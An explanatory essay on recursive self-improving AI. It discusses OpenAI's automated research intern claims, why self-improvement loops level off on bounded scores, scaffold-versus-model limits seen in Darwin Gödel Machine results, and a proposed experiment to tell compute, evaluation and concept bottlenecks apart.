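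OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, it defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

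That figure covers only successful tasks. If 60% of such tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 30% succeeded without help. Interventions matter more when tasks depend on one another. A chain of ten successful tasks, each with an even chance of needing help, would run without a person about once in a thousand attempts. OpenAI's system can therefore be very useful to a researcher and still be far from running a loop alone. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

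Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the announcement showing that OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Spending shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure what their research produces.

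In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models were improving elsewhere. If he is right, the models aren't yet improving at the part of the work that FURSI needs most. But a flat result isn't conclusive, because a score that counts only fully completed tasks can stay flat while a model masters one step after another, and then rise suddenly. Scores on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles followed this pattern during training.

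Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, is more optimistic. He told Schlak that self-improving AI is where image generation was ten years earlier, and that solutions already exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. This is close to saying existing concepts are enough. The systems built so far support his view for small software improvements, but they don't yet show that refinement will also produce good research judgement or a model that learns from far less data.

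### Why a loop levels off

Some saturation comes from the way researchers keep score. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives the simple mathematics. If a score *V* can't exceed 1, and round *t* raises it by *η*ₜ on average, then

*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ 1 − *V*₀.

An agent that starts at 20% on a fixed test can gain at most 80 percentage points, however many rounds of self-improvement it runs. Its gains must eventually shrink even if its ability keeps growing, so its score can't show unbounded improvement.

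An unchanged language model may cap improvement at a lower level. The paper assumes that every model has a best possible score over all the scaffolds it could ever build, so rewriting its scaffold can't take it past that score. Running many copies with different scaffolds doesn't remove the limit either. But an agent can still extend what it can do for a long time before reaching the limit. In one example, an agent writes a script that runs tests separately, then uses it to check repairs that it couldn't check before.

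The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on SWE-bench suggest that the scaffold and the model can limit each other:

| Language model | First agent | Agent after self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The newer model did not help the first agent, but it raised the improved agent's score by 9.5 points. Someone who tested the newer model only with the old scaffold would have wrongly concluded that the older model wasn't limiting the system.

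*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* suggests a different explanation, that self-improving AI has a threshold which depends on how well a system can represent itself. This resembles the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build equal or better ones. The contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the Self-Taught Optimizer fits this idea, but GPT-4 was also better at programming. The paper adds that loops that retrain the model risk model collapse, in which successive models trained on their predecessors' output become steadily worse.

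In the dispute over human concepts, it matters whether a loop stops improving because it has run out of useful concepts, because it needs more computing power, or because its fixed evaluation no longer rewards real improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* emphasizes evaluation because every kind of system it covers depends on a reliable signal of improvement.

To separate these causes, an experimenter could run a loop until it levels off, save its whole archive, and continue from that point in eight copies. The copies would cover every combination of three changes:

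- ten times as much computing power,
- new and harder practice tasks, with a better way of scoring them, and
- an explanation of a relevant concept that researchers published after the model's training text ended.

The copies that didn't get the new concept would get an equally long explanation of a familiar one, in case extra advice of any kind helps. The experimenter would score all eight on a test that none of them had used. Preferably, the test would have no nearby limit on scores, such as measuring how little computing power they need to train a small model to a given standard. The language model would stay the same, because a stronger one might both know more concepts and make better use of computing power.

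If more computing power alone restarted the gains, the loop still had improvements to find with its existing concepts. If only the new tasks and scoring restarted them, the old evaluation was the limit. If only the new concept did, a shortage of concepts would be the best explanation. The combinations should be tested too, because two limits may apply at once, as the scaffold and the model seem to have done in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Running each copy five times would take 40 runs, which is a lot of computing but possible for a small loop.

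The hyperagents' grading task hints at what such an experiment might find. The system started from a human-designed grader that scored 67% and reached 70% after 200 rounds. It had reached only 64% when it started from agents that had evolved on other tasks, so higher scores were still possible on the test. Human design may have supplied something the loop hadn't found. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and nobody gave the 64% version more computing power.

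A new concept might also work only because its explanation reveals the answer, so the experimenter should check whether the system can use the concept on problems the explanation doesn't mention. If the gains after the restart continued for much longer than before, a single missing concept may have been holding the loop back. If they soon stopped again and each further restart needed another concept from people, the loop would depend on ideas it couldn't produce, as Benson-Tilsen would expect.
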